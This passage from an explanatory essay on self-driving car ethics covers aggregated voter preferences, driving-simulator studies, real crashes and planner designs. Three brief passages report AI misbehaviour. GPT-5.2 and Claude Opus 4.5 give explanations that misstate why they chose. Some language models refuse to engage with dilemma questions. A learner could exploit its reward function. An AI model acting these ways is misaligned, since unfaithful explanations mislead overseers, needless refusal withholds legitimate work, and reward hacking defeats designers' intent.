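In the second step, the probability that voter *i* prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is

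*P*(*x* over *z*) = Φ(*β*ᵢ · *x* − *β*ᵢ · *z*)

where *β*ᵢ · *x* is the voter's score for *x*. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts a difference of 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. The computer picks the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

Suppose three voters, with invented weights, consider a simplified dog case in which braking is certain to kill the dog and swerving the pedestrian.

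| | Weight per dog killed | Weight per person killed | Brake score minus swerve score | Chance of preferring to brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | −1 | −3 | 2 | 98% |
| Voter 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 84% |
| Dog lover | −3 | −1 | −2 | 2% |
| Average weights | −1.67 | −2 | 0.33 | 63% |

The car brakes, as two of the three voters would prefer. But if the dog lover's weight for a dog were −6, the average difference would be −0.67 and the car would swerve into the pedestrian, even though two of the three voters would still prefer to brake. This could happen even if the dog lover cared no more strongly than the others, because in this model a voter can get large weights just by answering very consistently.

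Noothigattu and colleagues checked how often averaging changes the outcome. In 3,000 test cases with two options each, the averaged model's choice matched the result of a vote based on the separate models 98.2% of the time. With ten options, the match rate fell to 95.1%. These figures measure how well the system summarises its voter models, not whether the models are accurate or the voters are right. The average voter answered only about 14 questions. In a simulation with invented voters, the system identified the correct winner 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100.

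In the original dog case, the pedestrian faced a 10% risk rather than certain death. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their data lack probabilities and degrees of harm. An engineer might try to fill the gap by multiplying each voter's weight for a person by 10%. For the three voters, the weighted harm of swerving would then be 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, compared with 1, 1 and 3 for braking. All three would count as votes to swerve towards the pedestrian, although nobody asked the voters about a 10% risk.

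The weights can't support this calculation because they describe how reliably someone chooses one certain death over another. They don't imply that the first voter thinks a person is worth exactly three dogs. Noothigattu and colleagues make a similar point about kidney patients. If people prefer to treat a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that the young patient is nine times as valuable to society.

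### Choices at a virtual wheel

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car. Unlike survey participants, they had to steer under time pressure. Two obstacles emerged from fog, one in each lane, and participants had either one or four seconds, depending on the trial, to choose a lane with the arrow keys. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups.

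A model with five categories (nothing, objects, animals, people and groups) predicted 91.2% of the four-second choices. Giving each obstacle its own value raised this only to 91.6%. People therefore behaved roughly as if they ranked humans above animals and animals above objects, which is also the Ethics Commission's ranking. The dog had the highest value of any animal.

When one lane was empty, people mistakenly hit the obstacle in the other lane in 12.0% of trials when they had one second to decide, compared with 2.8% when they had four. A human driver in the dog case would also have about one second, since a car at 50 km/h covers 15 m in that time. A car that copied human drivers in such cases would copy many errors. Sütfeld and colleagues see the inconsistency as an argument for letting software decide.

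Most participants were students or visitors to a philosophy conference. The researchers also excluded three people whose choices contradicted the model's predictions in more than half of their trials. Excluding them may be reasonable when describing typical behaviour, but the designers of a car meant to represent the public would need a better reason for ignoring dissenters.

*Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* tested how 189 participants chose between people in a virtual driving experiment. Only seven participants hit two people instead of one. Most still hit the single person when that meant driving onto the pavement to avoid a larger group in the road. A car trained on these choices would probably do the same, which conflicts with the German commission's ban on sacrificing people who aren't involved in creating the risk. Some participants said afterwards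 that the car had seemed too slow to kill anyone, so they may have been choosing between injuries rather than deaths. Sivill fitted a model of individual and group preferences to these data and predicted the choices with 82% accuracy.

In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) tested whether people choose differently in simulated driving than in a survey. They presented similar traffic dilemmas as text and as realistic scenes, on ordinary screens and in headsets, and the choices were much the same. Participants saved children in about 90% of cases and elderly people in about 10%. When participants had only 1.2 to 1.6 seconds to decide, their preference for the young weakened, perhaps because they misidentified the figures or pressed the wrong key.

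Other dilemmas produce larger gaps between what people say and what they do. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, including an experiment in which participants could save several people by pushing someone off a footbridge. In virtual reality 70% pushed, but only 20% endorsed pushing in a survey. In another experiment, 32 people in a driving simulator had two seconds to react, and they often hit a group of five pedestrians even when they could have avoided hitting anyone.

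Survey answers may be a fair guide to what people do in a traffic simulator when they have about four seconds to act, but they are a poor one when people have only one or two. Simulators also differ from real roads, because nobody gets hurt and researchers have usually not let people simply brake. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes people's preference for an emergency stop in the lane, which suggests that ruling out braking matters.

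### Asking a language model

A developer might instead use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, because it was trained on a great deal of human writing about right and wrong. Engineers have begun to build driving software on such models, so several researchers have tested how the models answer the same dilemmas.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 configurations on up to 10,000 Moral Machine scenarios each. For every configuration, Takemoto calculated the nine preferences that the original experiment had measured in people. The distance from the human average is

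*D* = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²]

where each *m* is one of the model's preferences and each *h* is the matching human one. Larger models were closer to people. A model ten times the size had a distance about 21% smaller, so halving the distance would take a model roughly 1,000 times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, and the advantage was greater for small models.

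Being closer to the human average doesn't necessarily make a model more moral. That average includes a preference for people of high social status, so a model that ignores status scores worse than an otherwise identical model that shares the human bias. Takemoto acknowledges that the measure compares models to a mostly Western group of participants, not to a universal moral standard.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* reports that in initial testing, some models often refused to engage with these dilemmas because of their safety training. Refusing may be sensible for a chatbot, but a car about to hit someone has to choose.

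The models' explanations can also be misleading. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stayed on course, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. An investigator who trusted that principle would have expected it to stay on course again when the researchers swapped the men and women, killing the women. Instead, it swerved and killed the men. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Newer models have since replaced both.

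Such cases weren't typical. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly about topics such as health and income. They asked other models to use the explanations to predict the answer to a slightly altered question. The explanations improved the predictions' accuracy by 11–37% of the maximum possible gain, but 5–15% of them were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong.

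All of these tests collected written answers. A driving system built on a language model also learns from driving data, and its decisions on the road may differ from the original model's answers.

### Are common choices good choices?

Keeling (2017), in a commentary with the same title as the 2017 virtual-reality study, objects that facts about how drivers allocate harm don't entail anything about how cars should allocate it. Keeling also thinks we can reasonably expect more of engineers than of drivers in a crash, because engineers have time to think. On this view, developers should start from one of our best moral theories, even if the car later modifies it by learning.

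LaCroix similarly objects that scoring machines against the Moral Machine results treats survey data as a proxy for moral facts. Noothigattu and colleagues recognize that they have no agreed moral truth to work from, and propose using voters' opinions as an approximation. They cite an argument that combining many people's moral views could produce better decisions than any one person would make, because individual mistakes cancel out. But mistakes cancel out only when they go in different directions, so averaging preserves a prejudice that most voters share.

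Better-informed voters would help with the problem of snap judgments. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project in which a few dozen donors, volunteers and other stakeholders of a Pittsburgh food charity decided how to distribute donations. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models built from their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. A city could ask a similar panel about robotaxis, including questions about 10% risks. The panel's answers wouldn't automatically be right, but they would deserve more weight than clicks on a website or one-second reactions.

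### What if people's choices are prejudiced?

The Moral Machine's participants favoured women, people of healthy weight and people of high status. Rule 9 of the German guidelines forbids cars to choose between people on such grounds, and Noothigattu and colleagues also question whether gender and profession should count. An engineer could fairly easily set the weights for these traits to zero in their system. But deciding which public preferences to delete is a top-down moral judgement, so the result is a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up ethics.

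Removing the influence of social status is harder with a neural network trained on camera images, because it has no separate weight for status that an engineer could delete. Even if nobody labels the people in the images by wealth, the network could respond to their clothes or the neighbourhood.

Language models can learn prejudice even when nobody surveys the public. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested whether four models consistently affirmed basic rights for 213 social groups. The original models failed in 11.97% of cases, and versions trained as chatbots failed in 9.85%. A technique that searches for answers consistent with one another reduced the failure rate to 4.1%. Although the tests did not involve driving, they suggest that developers can reduce learned prejudice but not eliminate it.

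It is also difficult to infer people's reasons from their choices. A visitor to the Moral Machine who saves three law-abiding women rather than one jaywalking man may care about numbers, gender or the law. Many varied questions can separate these factors statistically, but the answers don't show why each one matters. Someone may save the law-abiding because they deserve to be saved, or because sparing jaywalkers would encourage jaywalking. Evidence that jaywalkers don't respond to such incentives would undermine only the second reason, and the weight given to obeying the law doesn't show which reason the visitor had.

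### Does trial and error avoid the limits of written rules?

Some machine ethicists argue that every top-down approach has fundamental limits that reinforcement learning avoids. In driving, for example, rule-writers can't foresee every combination of a dog, a wet road, a van behind and a child half hidden by a hedge. A simulated car can be trained on millions of such combinations and learn responses that nobody would have thought to write down.

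But someone still has to set the rewards. In the dog case, where swerving carries a 10% risk of hitting a pedestrian, the car will learn to swerve if the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is less than ten times the penalty for hitting a dog. The car can learn how to stop in time through practice, but in this case the designer has already decided who matters more by setting the penalties.

Defenders can reply that the reward could come from human feedback on simulated manoeuvres, so nobody has to write the numbers. The car could then learn from judgments about whole situations, including the gentle braking and small risks that the Moral Machine left out. But relying on human feedback would also bring back the problems of prejudice and of mistaking popular choices for right ones.

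A learner can also satisfy its reward without doing what the designer wanted. Sivill cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a sufficiently intelligent machine might exploit its reward function. A simple planner could do something similar. If the simulation penalises the car only for what it hits, the car may learn to stop abruptly for every dog and let the van behind crash into it. The designer could add a penalty for being hit, but would first have to foresee the problem, as someone writing a rule would.

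## Do real crashes look like these dilemmas?

Mostly they don't. In the best-documented collisions between self-driving cars and people, the software misinterpreted the scene or could do little except brake. None of the cases below involved a car choosing between two victims.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first known pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. The car was a modified Volvo with one operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

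The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit, when its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled each detected object and used the label to predict the object's path. It generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't use them to work out that Herzberg was crossing the road.

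| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
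| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software began "action suppression", a one-second delay before any emergency braking. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently. When the delay ended, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, because its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to soften a collision it couldn't avoid. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

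The software could not have applied a moral ranking, because it never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian and, until the last 1.5 seconds, predicted that she would stay out of the car's way. Nor did the car have to choose between hitting her and hitting someone else. It was 74 m away 3.9 seconds before impact. Braking steadily at about 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in that distance, and the software was allowed to brake at up to 7 m/s².

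Uber's values did affect the design, though. The one-second delay made the ride smoother but increased the danger to anyone the software noticed late. The car was about 22 m from Herzberg when the delay began. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about 28 km/h instead of 63 km/h. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

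Fortune (2019) quoted an NTSB finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", but the final report is more qualified. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians and measured their movement, but it never made that prediction in this case.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the object's label changes, and brakes as hard as allowed even when braking can only reduce the impact.

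### Later collisions with people

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. After stopping, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. Cruise said in its recall notice that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after many minor crashes because it clears the road. Here it was dangerous, but the software had not detected that anyone was under the car. The Waymo that killed the cat KitKat may also have failed to detect the animal underneath it.

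In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to under 10 km/h) before contact, and the child had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. With the same braking over the same distance, a car starting at just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. So the important moral choice was probably the approach speed, which the software set before the child appeared.

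Several other serious cases began with a human driver's mistake. In July 2026, a car in Los Angeles hit a woman pushing a cart across the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). The same month, a driver making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into a stopped Waymo. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report, which describes the injuries as serious. In Dallas that August, a man died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

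The stationary car in Miami Beach had no choice to make. The Dallas case resembles the start of the Cruise case. It suggests that it would be more useful for designers to test whether a car detects a person who suddenly arrives from another lane, and whether the car stays still afterwards, than to test how it chooses between victims.

### How safe are driverless services?

Waymo publishes its own safety figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, produced an independent estimate and summarised it in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

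| Producer | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Over 270 million, to the end of June 2026, in five metropolitan areas | Estimated crash rates of human drivers on surface streets | 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths |
| IIHS | About 50 million, in four cities | About 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and period | 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police |

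Waymo, which counts crashes regardless of fault, estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. This implies about 185 injury crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

Companies must report even trivial bumps to the government, so for *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers read the companies' crash descriptions and counted only crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified, according to Carrier Management (2026), including 64 that involved Waymos with nobody at the wheel. Those 64 amount to about 1.3 per million miles, compared with roughly 4 for human drivers. Somebody else might classify borderline crashes differently, but many crashes would have to be misclassified to close a gap that large.

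Neither estimate establishes how often these cars kill people, because fatal crashes are rare. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, and at that rate human drivers would have only about three fatal crashes in 270 million miles. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the results may not apply to country roads or to other companies.

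The figures offer some evidence against the worry that self-driving cars might protect their occupants by endangering everyone else. According to Quartz, Waymo's cars were in crashes that injured pedestrians 93% less often than human drivers through March 2026. If the cars were shifting a lot of risk onto pedestrians, that reduction should be much smaller. A small bias is still possible, because a car that pays constant attention might injure far fewer pedestrians even if it slightly favoured its passengers.

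### Are dilemmas the wrong model?

Crash dilemmas are usually versions of the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In it, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) lists the usual complaints about applying the problem to cars: the cases offer only two options, fix the outcomes in advance, assume the car knows everything about its surroundings, and seem very unlikely to happen.

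A real car has to act on uncertain estimates of nearly everything around it. In one of Goodall's examples, a car estimates a 90% chance that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road if she is there, and a 2% chance that another vehicle is in its blind spot. Multiplying the first two figures gives a 63% chance that someone will run out. The car can change lanes, slow down, or do a little of both. A trolley case leaves out these intermediate options and starts when it is too late for the best one, slowing down early.

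The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that cars are unlikely to face such dilemmas except at speeds where they probably lack the control to make a meaningful choice. This seems right about most city driving but too strong in general. For example, a bus on a two-lane bridge might swerve into the car's lane, and the car would have to either brake and hit the bus or steer into the side of the bridge.

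Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, defends much the same default as Hölzer, which is to brake in a straight line regardless of who is in front of the car. In these dilemmas the obstacle is always too close for the car to stop in time, so any swerve that avoids it must be sharp for the car's speed and could make the car lose control. Davnall quotes Andrew Chatham, a Google engineer, who said in 2016 that the answer is almost always to "slam on the brakes". The argument assumes working brakes and covers only collisions that involve no other road vehicle.

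Whether a car needs less room to stop or to swerve depends on its speed. Suppose it has to move 2 m sideways to miss someone, and can either brake or accelerate sideways at 7 m/s². Ignoring the need to straighten up afterwards, stopping takes less distance than swerving below about 38 km/h and more above it. A fast car therefore has more to gain from swerving, but it is also more likely to skid or roll over.

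### Passing a cyclist

Goodall instead proposes risk management, which treats ordinary driving as a continuous distribution of small risks. The car compares the expected harm of its options whenever it chooses a speed, lane position or following distance, even when nobody is in immediate danger.

Suppose a car with one passenger comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road. According to Goodall, in 2015 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $9.4 million and an hour of a person's time at $13.30. The risks below are invented, and the example omits injuries for simplicity.

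| Option | Cyclist deaths per billion passes | Deaths in head-on crashes per billion passes | Time lost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at 50 km/h, leaving 1 m | 40 | 2 | None | 39.5 cents |
| Pass at 50 km/h, leaving 1.5 m | 10 | 8 | None | 16.9 cents |
| Pass at 30 km/h, leaving 1.5 m | 2 | 2 | 5 seconds | 5.6 cents |
| Stay behind until the road widens | 1 | 0 | 20 seconds | 8.3 cents |

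The car passes slowly and leaves a wide gap. At 50 km/h, moving half a metre further from the cyclist prevents deaths overall but quadruples the risk of a fatal head-on crash. A car programmed to put its occupants first would therefore leave the smaller gap if it had to pass at that speed. A car programmed to rank life strictly above convenience would stay behind the cyclist, however long it took.

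No single pass looks like a moral dilemma, because the risk is so small. But across a billion passes, choosing the slow pass instead of staying behind would kill three more people and save passengers a total of about 475 years of waiting.

Goodall sees two main advantages in this method. Investigators can trace the calculation, as they can with written rules, and the car always has a recommended action, even when written rules would conflict. Strict rules can also lead to reckless driving. Goodall argues that under Gerdes and Thornton's ranking of collisions, a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of avoiding another vehicle when it could have braked and had only a mild crash.

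Another problem with the method is that its totals don't show who bears a risk, who benefits from it and who decides. Goodall takes these questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. In the example, the cyclist bears most of the risk, the passenger saves time, and the manufacturer decides. The cyclist gains nothing and hasn't agreed to the risk. One response would be to give less weight to the passenger's time. If the designer counted it at less than about half its official value, the car would stay behind the cyclist.

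Discrimination can also be unintentional. A car might leave extra room behind vehicles that do more damage in a collision, and these are usually heavier. It would then hit small, cheap cars more often, and their owners tend to have less money. Goodall doesn't think this makes such a policy wrong in itself, but thinks designers should have to justify it morally.

Finally, the $9.4 million figure applies to preventing statistical deaths, before anyone knows who would die. Nobody may kill a particular person by paying that amount, and rescuers don't stop digging for trapped miners once they have spent it. Goodall suggests that the value placed on a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. A car could then accept tiny risks to cyclists in general but almost never a large risk to one of them.

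### Do simplified cases still matter?

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) replies that a case can be useful even if it never happens. The ideal gas law, for example, describes the behavior of many real gases even though no real gas is ideal. Similarly, a simplified dilemma can isolate one moral factor that also matters in messier situations.

Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could brake, and the motorcyclist would kill several pedestrians, or it could accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving the pedestrians. If minimising harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks it is permitted to brake, which implies a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. A designer who accepts this has learned something about what the car should weigh,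 even if this situation never occurs.

Goodall accepts a version of this point. If a car programmed to maximise safety had to hit one of two motorcyclists, it would always hit the one wearing a helmet, and many people would find that unfair to the rider who took precautions. The case is artificial, but it exposes a flaw in the rule before anyone installs it in a car.

The harder objection is that reasoning about risks is different from reasoning about certain outcomes. Keeling answers with the standard model of decisions under risk, which works like the expected-harm calculation but counts good outcomes as well as bad ones. Keeling argues that designers can't calculate an expected value until they know what makes an outcome better or worse, and that trolley cases help them work this out.

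Davnall rejects this two-stage approach, using an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried. Building a sports stadium carries a small risk of killing a worker. If the city first asked whether sports entertainment is worth a worker's life, it would presumably answer no and never build anything. Instead, the city has to decide how much to spend on safety, and the risk is part of that decision from the start.

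Keeling's model can account for some of this, because its outcomes can include facts about how people were treated, such as whether the car exposed someone to danger for another person's convenience. But trolley cases involve no uncertainty, so they can't show how bad it is to impose such a risk. In the cyclist example, they might establish that the cyclist's life matters more than the passenger's time, which hardly anyone doubts, but they don't help the designer decide between five seconds and 20. Simplified cases therefore seem useful only for finding factors that a design has overlooked and rejecting rules that give terrible answers.

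Himmelreich raises a different objection, that society needs a compromise more than the correct answer to a dilemma. Keeling agrees that the public must broadly accept whatever rules cars follow, but replies that public acceptance wouldn't excuse an immoral rule. Keeling concedes that feeding trolley cases directly into a car's decision-making is a mistake, partly because cars that learn don't make decisions by following explicit rules.

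### What do people in the industry think?

For *All things equal* (2025), Milford, Malgir and colleagues interviewed 46 experts about two dilemmas. Thirty-three of the experts had direct experience developing self-driving cars, ten had worked more generally on AI or automation, and three worked for regulators. In the first dilemma, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the second, a boulder falls in front of the car, which must either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian.

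The interviewer tested each answer by changing the facts, for example by adding people, altering their ages or putting one pedestrian on the wrong side of the road.

| Response to the changes | Experts |
|---|---|
| Kept their answers in both dilemmas | 13 |
| Changed their answers in both | 8 |
| Changed only in the first | 6 |
| Changed only in the second | 2 |
| Wavered without committing to a new answer | 11 |
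| Avoided the question | 6 |

The number of people at risk was the most common reason, cited by 17 experts. Some wanted to save more lives. Others argued that a car should keep further away from groups because their movements are harder to predict than one person's. One participant put the company's interests first and thought that saving a school bus over a single person would be better from "a company PR perspective", but then had second thoughts because the company would still have killed someone.

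Ten experts stressed the rules of the road. Several changed their answer to the first dilemma when they learned that one pedestrian was on the wrong side. In the second, some refused to let the car mount the pavement however many passengers it carried. One participant strongly objected to the idea of jaywalking, arguing that it deprives people of their own public space. This disagreement matters for cases like Herzberg's because designers who think people don't belong in the road may put less effort into predicting that they will be there.

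Responsibility mattered to ten experts, and eight of them would not sacrifice the pedestrian in any variation of the second dilemma. They reasoned that only the passenger had chosen to take the risk of travelling by car. Five would consider whether the victims were good people or valuable to society. Rule 9 of the German guidelines forbids this, and no car could detect those qualities.

Only three insisted on always protecting the occupant. One of them said they had heard from several companies that the people inside must survive. This is second-hand, but it is a reason to doubt that companies' private priorities always match their public statements.

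The counts don't measure how common these views are among engineers. Milford and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts, mostly in Western countries, and asked participants different follow-up questions, so the study doesn't show whether experts care more about numbers or about rules. Some participants who avoided the question were making a substantive point. One objected that "The car does not only have these two options" and wanted it to distribute risk according to several principles, which is close to Goodall's view.

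## How can ranked rules and weighed costs work in one planner?

A planner can use a strict ranking to protect human life and weighted costs to decide whatever the ranking doesn't. In the dog case, it could discard any path that endangers the pedestrian, then choose among the rest by weighing the dog's life, the passengers' comfort and the repair bill. But paths almost never tie exactly on risk to people, as in the case of the dog and the van.

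### Ranked layers of values

*Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) describes the Multi-valued Action Reasoning System (MARS), a top-down program that picks the morally preferred action from a short list. The user lists the values at stake, sorts them into ranked layers, and then scores each action's impact on each value: 1 if the action promotes the value, −1 if it goes against the value, and 0 if it does neither.

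In Badea's additive model, MARS adds up the impacts within each layer. If *i*(*a*, *v*) is the impact of action *a* on value *v*, the total for layer *k* is

*T*ₖ(*a*) = sum of *i*(*a*, *v*) over every value *v* in layer *k*

Action *a* beats action *b* if there is some layer *k* for which

*T*ₖ(*a*) > *T*ₖ(*b*), and *T*ⱼ(*a*) = *T*ⱼ(*b*) for every layer *j* above *k*

Values in the same layer can therefore offset one another, but the ranking between layers is strict.

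A designer might score the dog case like this:

| Value | Brake in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's life | 1 | −1 |
| Occupants' lives | 0 | 0 |
| Dog's life | −1 | 1 |
| Undamaged car | −1 | 1 |
| Low costs for the company (repairs only) | −1 | 1 |

With the same scores, two rankings lead to opposite choices:

| Layers, from the top | Totals for braking | Totals for swerving | Choice |
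|---|---|---|---|
| People; dog; car and company | 1, −1, −2 | −1, 1, 2 | Brake |
| Car and company; people; dog | −2, 1, −1 | 2, −1, 1 | Swerve |

Now suppose the company also counts the possible $3 million payout. That makes braking almost $300,000 cheaper, so the designer reverses the two scores for company costs. In the company-first ranking, both actions now total 0 in the top layer, so the planner compares them on the next layer, which contains the people, and the car brakes. This is an odd way to reach the right answer, because the ranking treated an undamaged car as equal to a saving of almost $300,000. Badea's weighted version multiplies each impact by a weight, so a designer could make the payout count for more than the dent.

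The scores also leave out probability. If −1 stands for any danger to a person, a one-in-a-million risk counts as much as a 10% risk. Badea allows finer scores, such as fractions between −1 and 1, so the designer could give swerving −0.1 for the pedestrian. But finer scores bring back the problem of rare ties.

Badea tested MARS by using it to reproduce the choices of earlier ethical reasoning systems. This shows that the method is flexible, but because it can reproduce so many moral views, it gives no reason to adopt any one of them. Badea expects that connecting abstract principles to what a machine's sensors detect will be hard.

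### Hard limits and weighted costs

A moving car has thousands of possible paths, and many planners choose among them using model predictive control. Several times a second, the software predicts how the car would move over the next few seconds, searches for the steering and braking commands with the lowest total cost, carries out the first of them and starts again.

Gerdes and Thornton give a simple cost function for a car that should follow a path smoothly:

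*J* = *C*₁ × (sum of squared distances from the path) + *C*₂ × (sum of changes in steering angle)

Raising *C*₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car stray further from the path. Other weights might make a robotaxi more comfortable for its passengers or keep an ambulance further from pedestrians.

A hard constraint against hitting a pedestrian ranks people's safety above comfort, travel time and wear on the car, which the planner can still weigh when choosing among the paths that meet the constraint.

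A planner with strict constraints returns no command when no path meets all of them. Engineers therefore give a constraint a slack variable, which measures how far the car breaks it, and assign a very high cost to that violation. The planner can then always find a path, and higher costs on more important constraints approximate a ranking. Gerdes and Thornton call the result a hybrid of rules and consequences, although people write both the rules and the costs.

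Their simulation of a blocked lane shows why even ordinary driving needs some flexible rules. When both lane boundaries were hard constraints, the car stayed stopped behind the obstacle, lengthening the blockage for everyone behind it. When the boundaries were soft constraints, the car could pass on the left if the road allowed overtaking and nothing was coming, or use the shoulder if the left lane was too dangerous.

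In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) tested related work on a closed course. An experimental car adjusted its speed in real time based on its estimate of whether a pedestrian would cross.

A recent version comes from Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of the lorry manufacturer Daimler Truck. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) sorts driving rules into four tiers. The penalty for breaking a rule is the size of the violation squared, multiplied by the tier's weight.

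| Tier | Rules | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Avoid collisions and stay on the road | 100,000,000 |
| Traffic rules | Obey speed limits and traffic lights, and follow the route | 100,000 |
| Comfort | Avoid hard braking, jerks and sharp turns | 100 |
| Efficiency | Keep a time gap to other traffic | 1 |

These weights produce a strong bias towards safety but not a strict ranking. Exceeding the speed limit by 1 m/s adds a penalty of 100,000. Being about 3 cm too close to the edge of the road adds the same penalty, because 100,000,000 × 0.032² is roughly 100,000. Squaring makes the penalty for very small violations tiny, so the planner will give up a centimetre of safety margin for a large enough gain elsewhere. A strict ranking would forbid this, though it may be sensible when the margin is generous.

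Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the controller in simulation on 150 complex traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded. It complied with safety and traffic rules 93.6% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the recorded human drivers and about 91.5% for each of two other planners. Giving all four tiers the same moderate weight widened the gap with the human drivers from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points, and giving them all the highest weight widened it to 1.03. So the order of the tiers seems to have mattered more than the size of the penalties. The controller came close to the human drivers on average, but it did about two percentage points worse than they did at staying on the drivable surface.

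An investigator could also learn a lot from the controller's logs, which record how far it breaks each rule in every cycle. It relaxed the route-following rule in about 17% of time steps and the collision rule in 2.5%. The collision rule requires a 3 m buffer, so the car can break it without hitting anything.

The design has a serious flaw in dilemmas. To keep the calculation fast, the controller uses one slack variable for all the rules in a tier at each time step, and sets it by the worst violation. If the car can't avoid hitting one person, hitting a second person equally directly at the same moment does not increase the safety penalty. Separate slack variables would fix this but take longer to compute. Hajieghrary and colleagues describe the controller as a research prototype that is not part of any production system. It had no separate term for 12 of the 25 rules in their evaluation,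 including yielding at crosswalks.

### Rules without a complete ranking

Engineers may not know how to rank every pair of rules, and a regulator may not want to. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method that allows some pairs to stay unranked. They developed it at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by Aptiv.

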